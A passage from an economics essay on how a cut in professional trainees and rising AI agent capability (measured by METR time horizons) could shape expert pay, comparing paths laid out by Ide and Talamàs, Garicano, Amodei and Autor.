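When a profession takes on fewer trainees, experts take a long time to become scarce. Suppose training takes eight years, experts work for 30, and a profession halves its intake in 2026. The number of experts stays the same until 2034 and then falls slowly, to 10% below its old level by 2040. If agents could do none of the experts' work, the remaining experts would earn about 30% more if the elasticity of demand were 0.4, and 5% more if it were 2.

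Agents will probably be much better by 2034. Even if METR's 27-hour horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach about 6,900 hours by then, or more than three years of full-time work. Naam's real-world figure of 12 minutes would grow to 51 hours at the same rate. Either trend may not continue, and Naam argues that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. But agents' progress would have to slow sharply for scarcity to dominate.

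Top pay could then follow one of these paths:

| Path | What agents can do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting rise | They stay well behind the best people in judgement | Clients keep buying more, or new kinds of expert work appear |
| A rise, then a fall | They catch up with the best people | Clients and employers come to trust them without an expert's review |
| Gains for a shrinking few | They overtake one group of experts after another, but not the very best | The few who remain ahead can serve most of the market |

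Ide and Talamàs's model can produce all three. In the earlier example, agents that can solve half of all problems raise the pay of a person who can solve 90% of them, but that gain is gone once agents can solve 95%. Someone who can solve everything keeps their high pay as long as the agents still fail at something. As the agents improve from 50% to 95%, the share of people who know more than they do shrinks from 50% to 5%. A survey that covered only the people still at the top would show high pay throughout.

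Garicano names two of these outcomes. Autonomous agents with basic knowledge lead to "superstars and displacement", while autonomous agents with expert knowledge lead to a "dystopia" of mass displacement. He adds a "great compression", in which AI has expert knowledge but can only give advice, so the gap between good and average professionals closes. Amodei expects a rise followed by a fall. The closest thing to a date is OpenAI's target of March 2028, but it covers only AI research, and OpenAI could miss it.

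Forecasts of agents' progress have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March she thought this was much too low, because one model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

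People who expect a lasting rise in pay often reply that new kinds of expert work will replace the old. *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) argues that the value of labour in rich countries comes mainly from expertise, the specialised knowledge that a particular goal requires. New goals create demand for new expertise. For example, few people designed tests for AI models for a living five years ago, and METR's researchers are still better at it than the models they test. In Ide's model, new tasks that need people also speed up learning, because they lead the best experts to take on more novices.

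New work will help today's top professionals only if they are the ones who can do it. A litigator with 30 years' experience may have no advantage over a young lawyer in a dispute about what an AI agent agreed to on a client's behalf. AI agents must also remain unable to do the work for long enough to justify the years spent learning it. The models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing tests in a single year, much less time than it takes to train a lawyer or a senior engineer.
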